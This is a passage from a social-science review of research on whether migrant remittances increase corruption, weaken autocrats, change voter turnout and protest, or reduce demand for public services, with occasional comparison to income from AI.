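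When Ahmed compared each country with its own past without using the instrument, remittances no longer had a significant effect on corruption, so the case depends on how good the instrument is.

Its main weakness is that oil prices also affect poor Muslim countries through trade, inflation, exchange rates and Gulf aid. Ahmed allowed for each of these, and his estimate barely changed. But when he used the same oil-price swings to study aid, he found that aid raised corruption almost as much, by 0.27 points per percentage point of GDP compared with 0.32 for remittances. The same swings can therefore make either aid or remittances appear to raise corruption. Ahmed and Eric Werker have also linked these swings to civil war. After oil prices fell in the mid-1980s and aid shrank, poor Muslim countries became 11 percentage points more likely to be at war, and a war can change how a country is governed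 regardless of how much migrants send home.

The relationship between the instrument and remittances is also odd. Ahmed's estimates imply that a higher oil price raises remittances more in Bangladesh than in Jordan, but the effect should be larger in Jordan if countries near the Gulf send the most workers there.

The estimate also describes very few countries. Only 11 of the 57 are Muslim countries whose remittances the instrument could affect: Bangladesh, Guinea, Jordan, Lebanon, Mali, Morocco, Niger, Pakistan, Senegal, Sudan and Turkey. Lebanon is the only one where remittances averaged a fifth of GDP. Nepal, Tonga and Tajikistan are not in the data.

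### Whether governments really cut services

Ahmed also tried to observe the substitution effect directly. For each extra percentage point of GDP in remittances, governments shifted about 3.4% of their budgets toward public employees' pay, which he treats as a sign of patronage, and cut the share going to subsidies and transfers by about 3.2 percentage points. Secondary school enrollment fell by 4.7 percentage points and measles vaccination by 5.5.

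These estimates are consistent with the theory, but they are too large to take at face value. They imply that remittances worth 10% of GDP would cut vaccination rates by 55 percentage points. For these outcomes, Ahmed controlled only for differences between continents, so lasting differences between countries on the same continent could distort the results.

The pattern doesn't match the model very well either. In the example above, the household's total use of services rises from 27 to about 35 when remittances arrive, because it buys more than the government cuts. Enrollment and vaccination rates count children regardless of who pays, so they should rise too. They could fall if most of the children affected came from families without a migrant, but that would be a worse outcome than the one Abdih and colleagues describe. Public health spending fell, but not by a statistically significant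 amount, and private health spending hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that families took over what the state gave up.

Ahmed's results do count against the other channel, in which remittances enlarge the tax base. He found that revenue from income and consumption taxes fell when remittances rose.

### Findings that point the other way

Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these difficulties because the regions share a constitution, a currency and a national government. Michael Tyburski compared Mexican states in a 2012 study and linked remittances to lower corruption, according to *Remittances* (2020). His dissertation, *Curse or Cure?* (2014), added an analysis of 127 developing countries from 2000 to 2010 and concluded that remittances are harmful in some countries and beneficial in others. His journal article of the same name attributes the difference to domestic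 politics, which shapes what governments and migrants each stand to gain.

*In search of the remittances resource curse across developing countries* (Ramkissoon, Deonanan and colleagues, 2025) used a new instrument and data on 135 countries from 1996 to 2020. It found no effect on corruption on average, even after allowing for democracy and the rule of law. When the study looked separately at countries with more and less corruption, it found that remittances, where they had an effect, increased corruption in countries that controlled it fairly well and reduced it in countries that controlled it badly. That is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's finding that the damage is greatest under autocratic rule, since the autocracies he studied were also the more corrupt countries.

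Using annual data on developing countries, Islam and Lee (2026) found in *Do Foreign Remittances Fuel or Fight Against Corruption?* that remittances significantly improved the control of corruption. The result held when they compared countries with their own past, removed changes common to all countries and used instrumental variables. The benefit was smaller in richer and more democratic countries. They attribute part of it to economic development and democratic progress, which they found that remittances encourage.

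| Study | Data | Effect of remittances on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Abdih and colleagues | 111 countries, compared with one another | Increase |
| Ahmed | 57 poor countries without oil, 1984–2004 | Increase, identified from 11 Muslim countries |
| Tyburski | 127 developing countries, 2000–2010 | Varies between countries |
| Ramkissoon and colleagues | 135 developing countries, 1996–2020 | None on average |
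| Islam and Lee | Developing countries, annual data | Decrease |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a cross-section, which compares countries at one time, and a panel, which follows them over several years. For example, one country might receive remittances worth 25% of GDP and have a lot of corruption, while another receives 5% and has little. Remittances look harmful in a cross-section of the two. If remittances in the first country then rise to 30% of GDP over ten years and its corruption eases slightly, while nothing changes in the second, a panel covering those years will make remittances look helpful. The two methods can therefore give opposite results without a mistake in either calculation.

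The cross-section may reflect old differences, such as the effects of a past war, that no set of control variables fully captures. A panel removes these lasting differences, but it can miss slow damage. If remittances weaken a civil service over thirty years, the change in any one year will be tiny. Corruption scores are also coarse, and in Ahmed's data they changed from one year to the next only about 14% of the time, usually by a single point.

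Panel studies also rely on recorded remittances, which rise when migrants switch from couriers to banks. A government that cleans up its banks may prompt this switch, and outside experts may rate the country as less corrupt in the same years. The data would then show remittances and honest government rising together, although the reforms caused both. An instrumental variable removes this bias only if it is unrelated to such reforms. Corruption can also create remittances. Ahmed describes a practice in India in which someone pays a bribe to an official's relative abroad, who sends the money home.

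Ahmed's data are also a panel, so the choice between a cross-section and a panel cannot fully explain why the results differ. His result differs from Islam and Lee's more because of his instrument and the few countries it describes. The newer studies cover more countries and later years, and neither finds that remittances generally increase corruption, so a universal remittance curse is unlikely. It is still plausible that remittances do harm in particular autocracies, and the countries that sent workers to the Gulf in the 1980s and 1990s may have been among them.

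None of this research tests the case that most resembles an economy run on AI. Abdih and colleagues and Ahmed both hold income per person roughly constant in their main estimates and ask what happens when remittances increase, as in the second column of the worked example. In the third column, outside income replaces taxed local work, and public services fall because revenue does, even if the government is no greedier than before. In practice, the size of the fall would depend on whether the state finds another way to tax the outside income.

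## The case that remittances free citizens from their rulers

A ruler who stays in power by handing out food, jobs and cash needs people who want those handouts, and a family that receives money from a son abroad wants them less. The money also makes it easier for the family to side with the opposition. These two observations underlie a theory of how dictatorships weaken, which the political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright set out in several articles and a 2022 book, *Migration and Democracy*. When Wright and Escribà-Folch discussed the book on the podcast Democracy Paradox, Wright said that money from abroad strengthens whoever controls it, and that families control remittances.

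The theory is about autocracies, most of which now hold multiparty elections. These elections are rarely fair, but the ruling party still has to get people to vote, and a poor result can endanger it.

### How the money changes behavior

Suppose a farmer in an autocracy starts to receive $100 a month from a brother abroad. He already dislikes the government, and he lives in a district that favors the opposition. He can now afford the bus fare and the loss of a day's earnings to join a march in the capital. If his neighbors receive money too, they can pay for food, phones and transport for a larger march. Migrants may also give directly to opposition parties and civic groups.

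The other farmer lives in a closely contested district. He mildly prefers the ruling party but wouldn't normally vote. At the last election, a local party agent gave him a bag of rice for turning up. This year the rice isn't worth the walk, so he stays at home, and the ruling party loses his vote without another party gaining it. Escribà-Folch explained on Democracy Paradox that most of what people call vote buying is this kind of turnout buying. Paying a mild supporter to vote costs less than paying an opponent to switch sides.

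In Hirschman's terms, emigration is a form of exit. The remittances it produces give the people who stay more voice and make them less loyal, meaning less willing to support the ruling party.

Wright said in the interview that mass protest takes money and organization as well as anger. He was replying to the view that remittances keep dictatorships calm, which many scholars assume because people with enough to eat have less reason to rebel. Abdih and colleagues treat a clinic built with migrants' money as something the government no longer has to provide, but Wright thinks it deprives the ruling party of a gift it could have exchanged for votes. He also thinks that building the clinic teaches residents to organize without the state.

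The theory also holds that abstention threatens dictators, because a ruling party uses huge majorities to look unbeatable. When its vote falls, allies may defect and donors may back its rivals. If it then rigs the count, the fraud can set off protests.

### Evidence on protest

Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright (2018), in *Remittances and protest in dictatorships*, tested the part of the theory about opponents. Protest counts are unreliable, especially in countries that censor the news, so they used a latent measure, which combines several imperfect indicators into one estimate of anti-government protest in each country and year. They compared this estimate with the remittances the country received over the previous two years, controlling for income, economic growth, population, net migration, protest in nearby countries and whether an election was near.

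Remittances increased protest in autocracies but not in democracies, according to data on 102 countries from 1976 to 2010. Escribà-Folch and colleagues argue that this is because opponents of an autocrat have few resources and few official ways to make demands, while people in a democracy can complain without extra money.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies may be less secure than the finding about autocracies. In a talk at Harvard, *On Model Dependence in the Estimation of Interactive Effects*, Matt Blackwell used remittances and protest as one of two test cases. He warned that researchers often let the effect they care about differ between two groups while assuming every other influence is the same in both. If economic growth calms protest in autocracies but not in democracies, for example, researchers who assume its effect is the same in both may wrongly attribute the difference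 to remittances. Blackwell argued that such results are highly sensitive to that assumption.

Escribà-Folch and colleagues then examined 2008 surveys from eight African autocracies. People who received remittances were more likely to protest than people who did not, but only in districts that favored the opposition.

The difference between districts is the most convincing part of the study because two other explanations don't predict it. If families with migrants were simply bolder than others, they should protest more everywhere, and if remittances made people content, recipients should protest less. Still, in opposition areas, the families most hostile to the government may also have been the most likely to send someone abroad, and a survey taken in a single year cannot rule that out.

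### The price of a vote in Mexico

The 2022 book found that, in autocracies, turnout and votes for the ruling party were both lower where remittances were higher. As with protest, the pattern in the African surveys fits the theory, since receiving remittances was linked to lower turnout mainly among poor people in swing districts, where ruling parties concentrate their spending on getting people to vote.

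However, migrants send home ideas as well as money. A Mexican who has lived in Chicago may tell his parents not to sell their votes. Researchers call this kind of influence social remittances, and it could weaken a ruling party just as money could. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI, since AI income would come without a relative who has lived under another government.

Pfutze (2014), in *Clientelism Versus Social Learning*, devised a way to tell the two apart. In his model, voting for the party she prefers gives a voter a satisfaction b, which is larger if she has strong democratic values. Voting also costs her some trouble, c, and she dislikes voting for a party to the extent that its views differ from hers, a distance d. A supporter of the ruling party votes without payment if b is at least c + d. If not, the party has to pay her an amount t that makes up the difference:

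u(M + t) − u(M) = c + d − b

Here M is her income, including remittances, and u is the satisfaction she gets from money. Each extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so t must rise with M.

In a made-up example, let u be the natural logarithm and let the shortfall on the right be 0.05. A voter with an income of 100 will turn out for a payment of about 5.1. If remittances raise her income to 150, her price rises to about 7.7. A party with 1,000 to spend could buy 195 voters at the old price but only 130 at the new one. The party will look for cheaper voters, so the people it drops may not be the ones who receive remittances.

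Stronger democratic values make it harder to pay someone to vote against her preference but cheaper to pay her to turn out, because she already wants to vote. They should also bring out people who used to stay at home. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions.

| | If money is the cause | If democratic values are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the ruling party | Fall | Rise, or fall slightly |
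| Votes for its main rival | Stay the same or rise by less than the ruling party loses | Rise, or fall slightly |
| Total turnout | Falls or stays the same | Rises |

Pfutze tested these predictions against Mexican municipal elections from 2000 to 2002. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had dominated Mexico for most of the twentieth century, and between 1946 and 1970 it lost fewer than 40 of more than 27,000 municipal elections. By 2000 it had lost the presidency, but it had governed about half of the municipalities in the data without interruption since at least 1980.

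Where more households had migrants, fewer registered voters turned out for the PRI, while turnout for its strongest local rival did not change significantly. The effect appeared only in municipalities that the PRI had governed without a break. This fits the explanation based on money. An earlier version of the research, *Do Remittances Promote Democratization?* (Pfutze 2008), found that remittances also made the opposition more likely to win.

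The result held when Pfutze used old migration routes as instruments to separate cause from correlation. His instruments were each state's migration to the United States in 1924 and each municipality's distance by rail from Ciudad Juárez, on the border. American employers recruited workers along Mexico's railways in the early twentieth century, and later migrants tended to follow earlier ones.

The main difficulty is that Pfutze could measure migration but could not separate its effects from those of remittances, because almost every Mexican household with a migrant received them. Migrants who stay on the electoral roll also lower turnout by being away. Their absence should reduce votes for every party, whereas only the PRI's fell. But in a town that the PRI had always won, many of the absent voters were probably its supporters. Pfutze tried three measures of the electorate to limit this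 problem, but none can show how the absent migrants would have voted.

### Parties that bid more

Parties sometimes keep buying votes even when remittances make them more expensive. González-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and Meseguer (2018), in *Remittances and vote buying*, studied El Salvador, where remittances then came to more than 15% of GDP and over 20% of the electorate received them. People often deny having accepted gifts from a party, so the researchers used a list experiment after the 2014 election. Interviewers read out a list of campaign activities and asked only how many of them each respondent had experienced. A randomly chosen group heard one extra item, about gifts or favors. The difference between the two groups' average answers shows how common the gifts were without anyone having to admit to one.

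Receiving remittances was the strongest predictor of being offered a gift. The parties mostly approached recipients who leaned right but were unlikely to vote, which suggests they were buying turnout. González-Ocantos and colleagues think the conservative party, ARENA, was probably responsible. A wider survey also found that parties approached recipients more often than other people in most of the ten Latin American countries it covered, but it is less reliable because it used direct questions about gifts.

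Meseguer co-wrote both this study and the theory it complicates, and the two can be reconciled. Because remittances make people less likely to vote, a party in a tight race has more reason to pay recipients to turn out. It may also be willing to pay more when a few thousand votes could decide the presidency. A party that has dominated for decades would lose from this change, because it used to buy the same votes cheaply and without competition.

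ARENA was also in opposition in 2014. If an opposition party does much of the buying, more patronage does not necessarily protect the government. Still, private income alone does not end patronage, and recipients can remain part of it while depending on it much less.

### From weaker rulers to new regimes

Protest and abstention can embarrass a dictator without removing him, so Escribà-Folch and colleagues also studied transitions to democracy. In the 2022 book, they report that remittances make these transitions more likely. Their earlier article, *Remittances and democratization*, argues that dictatorships that rule through a party are especially vulnerable because they keep support by spreading benefits widely. An autocrat who relies on a small circle of officers has less to lose when ordinary families stop needing those benefits.

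The book uses Senegal and Cambodia to illustrate how remittances destabilize autocratic rule, though only Senegal's ruling party lost power. It had governed since independence and gave up the presidency after losing the 2000 election. In Cambodia, where remittances may have helped citizens challenge the government, the opposition came close to winning the 2013 election and held large protests afterward, but the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

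The book's third case, The Gambia, most resembles the countries in this report. Remittances there averaged 11.9% of GDP from 2010 to 2018 and have since risen to more than a fifth. Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a coup in 1994, lost the 2016 election to Adama Barrow. Jammeh accepted the result, then rejected it, and left only after neighboring countries sent in troops. The election fits the theory, but the troops were at least as important as the vote in removing him.

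Remittances might also promote democracy through the economy as a whole. In *Do Remittances Contribute to Presidential Instability in Latin America?*, Acevedo (2023) counts Bearce and Park among the optimists. They argue that because recipients spend their money locally, shopkeepers and workers earn more too, even those with no relatives abroad. People with more to lose then want political rights that stop a ruler from taking it. The recipients themselves are often fairly well off; by one estimate, 80% of recipient households in the Philippines are middle-class.

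Bearce and Park compared changes in remittances with changes in countries' democracy scores, controlling for lasting differences between countries and trends common to all of them. Democracy scores rose with remittances on all three measures they used, though on one measure the long-run effect was not statistically significant at the usual level. Their explanation doesn't depend on people protesting or abstaining from voting, so it could be right even if Escribà-Folch and colleagues' theory were wrong.

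### Independence without patience for elected presidents

Citizens who depend less on their rulers do not necessarily become more democratic. Acevedo examined survey responses from across Latin America between 2004 and 2018 on whether a military coup would be justified if there were a lot of crime or corruption. People in households that received remittances were at least 3% more likely to say it would be than other people in the same country and year. The gap was wider in countries with more murders and more corruption.

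Acevedo argues that crime and corruption reduce what remittances can buy. A family that pays for guards or bribes has less left for food and school fees, so it wants a quick change of government that would let it spend as before. In support of this, recipients who described their own finances as very good were more favorable to a coup than those who described them as poor, while the pattern was reversed among non-recipients. But the result for corruption became weaker when Acevedo matched recipients with similar people who received no remittances, and recipients did not differ significantly from others in their general support for democracy.

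Coups are now rare in Latin America, but elected presidents still lose office early. Between 1978 and 2016, 19 did so without military intervention, for example through impeachment or forced resignation. Acevedo found that remittances alone did not make such exits more likely. But a president with six scandals was at much greater risk in a country where remittances equaled 10% of GDP than in one where they equaled 2%.

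Remittances did not add to the political danger that a weak economy poses to a president. Migrants send more money home in hard times, which may shield recipients from a recession and make them less angry at the president. If so, remittances make voters stricter about corruption but more forgiving of economic failure. That is an odd kind of accountability, but it contradicts the idea that recipients stop caring how officials behave.

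*Migrant money and political unrest* (2024) found a similar impatience in Latin America and the Caribbean. Recipients were no more supportive of peaceful, legal protest than other people, but they were more likely to approve of unlawful and disruptive protest. Their support for violence was connected to dissatisfaction with parties and politicians, especially those who use patronage to get people to vote. The survey measured only what people approved of, so it does not show that remittances cause riots.

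These findings are consistent with the claim that remittances weaken those in power, but not with the claim that they always help democracy. Weakening a dictator creates an opening for democracy, but in a country that is already democratic, the same independence from rulers can make people more willing to remove an elected president by force.

### Why Ahmed reached the opposite conclusion

Ahmed found that aid and remittances together keep autocratic governments in office and that remittances increase corruption. His research and that of Escribà-Folch and colleagues both covered many poor countries over much the same years, so the choice of countries alone is unlikely to explain why their findings differ.

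| | Ahmed | Escribà-Folch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Governments losing office; corruption | Protest; votes for ruling parties; transitions to democracy |
| Income studied | Aid and remittances combined (losing office); remittances (corruption) | Remittances |
| Main data | 97 countries, 1975–2004 (losing office); 57 countries, 1984–2004 (corruption) | 102 countries, 1976–2010 (protest) |

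Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Officials can steal more while citizens protest more, and the theft may be the reason for the protests. A dictator can lose office to one of his own generals without any move toward democracy. If remittances made coups less likely and democratic transitions more likely, Ahmed could find that governments last longer while Escribà-Folch and colleagues find that dictatorships more often give way to democracy.

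The most important difference, though, is Ahmed's instrument. Expensive oil brings poor Muslim countries more Gulf aid as well as more remittances, so rulers and families both gain. This is a serious problem because the theory being tested depends entirely on who receives the money. If a government survives an oil boom, the aid may be the reason. The protest study separates remittances from aid and uses evidence from far more countries than the 11 behind Ahmed's result on corruption.

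That study has its own weakness, because migrants send more money in hard times, when people are likely to protest anyway. Wright said in the interview that they also send more around elections. Controlling for growth and elections helps, but a political crisis can begin before a downturn or an election shows up in the data.

Researchers also disagree about how remittances affect government budgets. Ahmed expects them to let autocrats move money from services to patronage. In their book, Escribà-Folch and colleagues found no evidence that remittances increased autocrats' revenue, changed their spending or led to more repression. But other cross-country research has found that remittances are associated with higher military spending in autocracies and with higher spending on health and education in democracies. An autocrat who faces richer opponents might well spend more on soldiers, in which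 case remittances would strengthen both the regime and its opponents.

On balance, the evidence that remittances help an autocrat's opponents is stronger than the evidence that they protect the autocrat. It comes from several kinds of data, and the surveys show the effect among the people and in the places where the theory predicts it. It is less clear how often the effect is large enough to change a regime.

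### What the theory needs

The theory depends on the income being private and reaching many households. If a ruler could stop the payments to a family that joined a march, the money would make the family more dependent on him. Income from AI would have the same problem if officials could withhold it. The number of recipients also matters, because a few rich families cannot hold a mass protest or swing an election. Even then, independence has limits. Yemen's merchants, for example, could not stop the austerity program.

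The argument also requires that the government rely on buying support. In a talk at UCLA, Wright included economic blackmail among the methods that remittances weaken, because a threat to someone's livelihood is less frightening if part of that livelihood comes from abroad. Remittances offer less protection against a threat of prison, since they can pay for a lawyer but do not make the courts independent.

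Finally, citizens need an opposition to join. In the African surveys, remittances led to protest only where the opposition was already popular. Where a government has banned or broken its rivals, people who receive money from abroad may stop voting for the ruling party, but they have no organized alternative to support.

Remittances may do less to encourage protest when they are very large. Research on protests against crime in Mexico found that low to moderate remittances helped communities to organize, but that protest became less likely at higher levels, apparently because people had fewer economic and security grievances. Nobody knows whether protest against a national dictatorship would have a similar turning point. But most of the countries in these studies receive much less, relative to their economies, than Nepal, Tonga or Tajikistan, where remittances may already be large enough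 that the comfort they bring discourages protest more than the extra resources help it.

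## The case that recipients withdraw from elections and public services

People who live comfortably on remittances can become less likely to vote, as well as less likely to protest. A Mexican family that lives on a son's wages in Chicago keeps its income when the Mexican economy shrinks, and it can pay a private doctor when the public clinic is bad. Because the family depends less on how well the government performs, it may stop voting. López García and Maydom note in *Remittances, criminal violence and voter turnout* (2021) that most earlier research started from this idea.

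A rival theory, the resource model of participation, predicts that recipients will take part more, because politics requires time and money and remittances provide both. Both theories could be partly right if recipients give up one kind of political activity and take up another.

### Low turnout in Mexican towns

Goodman and Hiskey (2008), in *Exit without Leaving*, extend Hirschman's idea of exit to people who never leave. They argue that many people who stay in Mexican towns with high emigration disengage from politics. In the 2000 presidential election, turnout was lower in municipalities where more households received remittances. Survey respondents in high-emigration towns were also less likely to have voted, whether or not they belonged to a nonpolitical community group. But according to Duquette-Rury and Chen (2018), in *Does International Migration Affect Political Participation?*,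 Goodman and Hiskey also found more civic activity in these towns, so the withdrawal they describe is from elections rather than from public life as a whole.

The political scientist Roy Germano offers a reason in *Outsourcing Welfare* (2018), which treats remittances as a substitute for a welfare state because families get from relatives abroad the help that a richer government might give them. *The political economy of remittances*, a dissertation on Mexico, calls this a "transnational safety net" and argues that migrants carry more of the burden when their government's commitment to social insurance declines. Germano found that recipients in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East viewed the economy more favorably than non-recipients. In an earlier study of ten rural communities in Michoacán, Mexico, he found that people who depended on remittances were less likely to ask local officials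 for financial help, and less likely to reward or punish the ruling party for the state of the economy in the 2006 presidential election.

If that is typical, a government that mismanages the economy loses fewer votes in a country with many recipients. This loss of accountability may be limited to economic matters, since Acevedo found that recipients were less tolerant of corruption than other people.

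However, turnout can fall without people losing interest in politics. Pfutze's evidence from Mexico suggests that some of those who stopped voting had voted only because the PRI paid them.

In *International remittances, cash transfer assistance and voter turnout in Mexico*, López García (2018) tested whether remittances reduce voting because they replace help from the state. If so, remittance recipients who also get state aid should withdraw less than those who don't. She used Oportunidades, a federal program that paid poor families who met conditions on schooling, nutrition and health. In surveys from 2012 to 2016, remittance recipients were less likely to say they would vote if a presidential election were held that week, but the gap was no smaller among families in the program. Municipal turnout in 2012 showed the same pattern.

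These families had not stopped using the welfare state either. In 2014, 49% of Mexican households with remittances also received some form of state assistance, compared with 30% of households without them. The simplest version of the withdrawal argument, that families replace government support with money from relatives, is therefore wrong for much of Mexico. Pfutze's explanation is still consistent with these figures. Oportunidades chose families by measured poverty, so remittances could free a family from relying on a party agent's favors without affecting its right to a federal payment.

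### Smaller demands on the budget

Recipients might also keep voting but ask less of the government. Doyle (2015), in *Remittances and Social Spending*, starts from the idea that people support social insurance partly because they fear losing their income. A migrant who sends extra money in a bad year insures the family against that loss. Recipients should therefore want lower taxes and less social insurance, and elected governments should respond by spending less on social insurance.

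Doyle found that social welfare transfers fell as remittances rose in 18 Latin American countries from 1990 to 2009. He also found that people who received remittances were more likely than others to think their country distributed income fairly, which would give them less reason to want redistribution.

The effect builds up over time. *Remittances and Social Spending in Latin America*, an earlier version of Doyle's research, used an error-correction model, which separates the immediate response to a change from a slow adjustment toward a new long-run level. If, hypothetically, extra remittances eventually lowered social spending by 0.5% of GDP, and the government closed a fifth of the remaining gap each year, spending would fall by 0.1% of GDP in the first year and by a total of about 0.34% after five. A study that looked only at the first year would miss most of the cut. Doyle's result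 also held with an instrumental variable.

Abdih and colleagues also predict that public services will decline, but in their model officials cut them to enrich themselves. In Doyle's account, the government cuts spending because voters want it to, so accountability works as it should, at least for recipients. Families without a migrant are worse off in both accounts.

A budget looks much the same in either case, so Scholten, in *Investing in Voice*, suggests looking at recipients' behavior instead. Recipients should be politically active and press for lower taxes if citizens' preferences drive the cuts, but they should be making fewer demands if rulers cut spending because no one objects.

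Evidence on what recipients want is not clear enough to support Doyle's argument. Meseguer, Lavezzolo and Aparicio (2016), in *Financial remittances, trans-border conversations, and the state*, used surveys from 18 Latin American countries in 2008 and 2010 that asked whether the state should create jobs, reduce inequality and secure people's well-being. Recipients wanted the state to do slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it almost vanished when the researchers accounted for the kinds of people who receive remittances. People who often talked with relatives abroad wanted the state to do more, especially in countries that were poorer or spent little on social programs. These conversations seem to affect people's views more than the money does, and in the opposite direction.

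Recipients may also distinguish between national and local government. *Migrant Remittances and Local Taxes in Latin America* reports that they were more willing than other people to pay higher municipal taxes in return for better services. Those who were more willing also tended to make more demands on local authorities and take a greater part in community affairs. This is nearly the opposite of what Germano saw in Michoacán. His ten villages may be unusual, or people may stop asking an official for personal help while still expecting him to fix the road.

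### Fewer votes, more visits to officials

*Another resource curse?* (Dionne, Inman and Montinola, 2014) tested the withdrawal argument and the resource model together, using data on 27,713 people in 20 sub-Saharan African countries. Recipients' odds of voting were 17% lower than non-recipients', but their odds of contacting a government official were 15% higher and their odds of protesting were 16% higher.

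Odds are the chance that someone does something divided by the chance that they don't, so these percentages make the differences look larger than they are. If 75% of non-recipients vote, their odds of voting are 3 to 1. Recipients' odds, which are 17% lower, would be 2.49 to 1, a turnout of about 71%. If 10% of non-recipients protest, about 11.4% of recipients do.

Dionne and colleagues explain the pattern by how much effort each activity takes and what recipients get from it. Voting takes the least effort, but they think it rarely changes anything in the countries they studied, and recipients have less need for the gifts politicians offer in exchange for votes. Visiting an official takes more time, but it is more likely to work where officials hand out benefits person by person.

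The desire for private favors explains recipients' visits to officials better than it explains their protests. A visit can get the petitioner a permit or a school place. Anything won by protesting goes to everybody, including people who stayed at home, so recipients who only wanted private favors would have little reason to march.

Scholten offers an explanation for both. Recipients spend part of the money on schooling, housing and small businesses, and bad government can destroy the value of all three. A diploma, for example, is worth little if the good jobs go to ministers' relatives. Recipients therefore have more to lose from bad government, but voting does little to prevent it, because elections are too infrequent and politicians learn too little from them about what a voter wants.

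To test this, Scholten used a later round of the Afrobarometer survey, which interviewed 45,823 people in 34 African countries. About a fifth of them depended on remittances at least sometimes. These recipients were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely than comparable people to take part in each activity Scholten studied. For example, about 66% of them discussed politics, compared with 61.5% of others, and about 11% joined demonstrations, compared with 8%. Scholten left out voting because vote buying and local conditions affect it differently, so these results cannot show whether the fall in turnout persisted.

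Scholten also overstates the result by concluding that the relationship is positive in every country. The estimated variation between countries implies that, for contacting a member of parliament, it could be negative in about one country in ten.

### The Middle East and North Africa

Maydom (2024), in *Remittances and Political Participation in the Middle East and North Africa*, used three rounds of the Arab Barometer, a similar survey of Arab countries. He matched recipients with non-recipients of the same age, sex, education and type of home area, then compared how often they took part in nine activities. Recipients took part more often in all nine, including voting. The table converts his estimates and Scholten's into differences in odds so they can be compared with those of Dionne and colleagues.

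| Recipients' odds compared with other people's | Dionne and colleagues, 20 African countries | Scholten, 34 African countries | Maydom, Arab countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | −17% | – | +9% (national), +30% (local) |
| Contacting officials or politicians | +15% | +27% (councilor), +36% (MP) | – |
| Joining others to request government action | – | +25% | – |
| Protesting | +16% | +43% | +65% |
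| Belonging to a civil society organization | – | – | +54% |
| Belonging to a political party | – | – | +69% |

It is still unclear why recipients vote more in Arab countries and less in Africa and Mexico. Maydom cites a 2021 study by Abby Córdova and Jonathan Hiskey, which found that remittances raise turnout in the poorer countries of Latin America and lower it in the richer ones. But he points out that many African countries are poorer still, and recipients there vote less. He also suggests that independence from the government may matter more in Arab countries because their politics are more authoritarian.

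Maydom also interviewed 63 recipients in Jordan and Tunisia in 2016. To avoid leading them, he did not ask directly whether the money had made them more active, but several drew the connection themselves. In Jordan, Muhammed had spent much of his time caring for his sick mother until an uncle in Chicago began paying for her treatment. He then helped to organize protests for a day laborers' union. Farid, a Tunisian student activist, compared his uncle's support to an insurance policy, without which he would have had to find a job.

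Most of these people had wanted to be politically active before the money came. Musa, who had joined Jordan's Islamist opposition party, said he would have supported it even if his father had been at home, but remittances gave him the time to be active. The women who described taking part all worked through charities, while the men joined unions, parties and protests. Money and free time evidently did not remove the barriers that keep women in these countries out of politics.

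Maydom thinks the interviews gave little support to the idea that remittances make people feel independent of the government, though Wajd's story comes close. Wajd had marched in Jordan in 2011 and saw no connection between his protesting and the money his brother sent from Dubai. But having his brother's employer in another country protected him. Wajd said that if his brother, a teacher, had still been working in Jordan, he would have worried that his brother might lose his job because of the family's protests.

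Maydom found his interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in Amman and Tunis, so the interviews show how remittances can lead to political activity but not how often they do.

### Private clinics and public bribes

If the withdrawal argument is right, recipients should also leave public schools and clinics for private ones, and then stop caring about the public ones. Some evidence supports the first step. Meseguer and colleagues cite a study in which remittances moved middle-income families from public to private health care. Scholten cites research from Ghana in which households with international remittances spent between 3% and 5.7% more on health, education and housing than similar households without them. Those increases are too small to suggest that most recipients have left the public system.

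Many recipients could not withdraw from public services even if they tried. Yeandle and Doyle (2023), in *Remittances and corruption perceptions in Africa*, argue that private alternatives are scarce in much of Africa, and that some things, such as a passport or a driving license, come only from the state. A family with more money may therefore deal with officials more, as it registers a car, connects a house to the electricity grid or keeps a child in school for longer.

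In the same 34 countries that Scholten studied, people who depended more on remittances did have more contact with public schools, document offices, utilities and police checkpoints. Their use of public clinics and requests for police help did not differ significantly. The effect was small. A typical increase in dependence raised the probability of contact by about 1%. Recipients who had contact also paid bribes more often, especially if they were poor, perhaps because richer recipients already had good access to services.

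Recipients got little for the bribes they paid. They went without medical care, clean water, cooking fuel and food about as often as other people did. They were more likely to consider local officials and judges corrupt, but that difference largely disappeared when Yeandle and Doyle compared people who had paid similar bribes. This supports the researchers' view that recipients learn about corruption by paying bribes. Yeandle and Doyle acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't prove this, since the need to pay bribes might also make people depend more on relatives abroad.

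*Migration, remittances and petty corruption in Africa* (2026) develops the argument with group discussions among recipients and a list experiment in Ghana, the technique also used to uncover vote buying in El Salvador. It concludes that recipients cannot easily replace government services, so they use their money to seek preferential access to them. Paying bribes then makes them think worse of the government and less willing to pay tax. *Remittances and Bribery in Africa* adds that people in countries with larger remittances relative to GDP are more likely to pay bribes, but the link is weaker where the government controls corruption well.

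Doyle argued that remittance recipients in Latin America want less from the state, but has also found that recipients in Africa turn to it more. The two findings are compatible, because a relative abroad can provide insurance against a bad year but often can't provide a school place or a water connection.

On this evidence, recipients mostly change how they take part in politics. They vote less in Mexico and in the 20 African countries, but they do more of other kinds of political activity in every large survey here that measured it, and in Arab countries they also vote more. The change can still weaken accountability. A vote helps decide who governs everyone, while a visit to an official, especially with a bribe, may only get one family served sooner. If better-off families solve their problems that way, an official can satisfy them without improving the service. Protests and joint requests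 don't have this drawback, and recipients do more of those too, so the shift is not entirely a retreat into private deals.

### The money or the missing relative

Households that receive remittances are usually missing a member who left to work elsewhere. Income from AI would not require anyone to leave, so if that absence causes the low turnout or the extra protests, they are weak evidence of how AI income would affect politics.

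Surveys question only people who are at home, so their turnout figures aren't distorted by emigrants who are still on the electoral roll. But a migrant's absence also affects the relatives who stay. A wife may go to the town hall because her husband is not there to do it. A son may have more chores and less time for meetings. Relatives who plan to follow the migrant may lose interest in who governs a country they expect to leave. Maydom's results suggest that this last effect is substantial. People who wanted to emigrate had 19% lower odds of voting in national elections and 57% higher odds of protesting than people who did not. Dionne and colleagues found the same combination of less voting and more protest among recipients. If African recipients are also more likely to be planning to leave, some of the apparent effect of money could be an effect of those plans.

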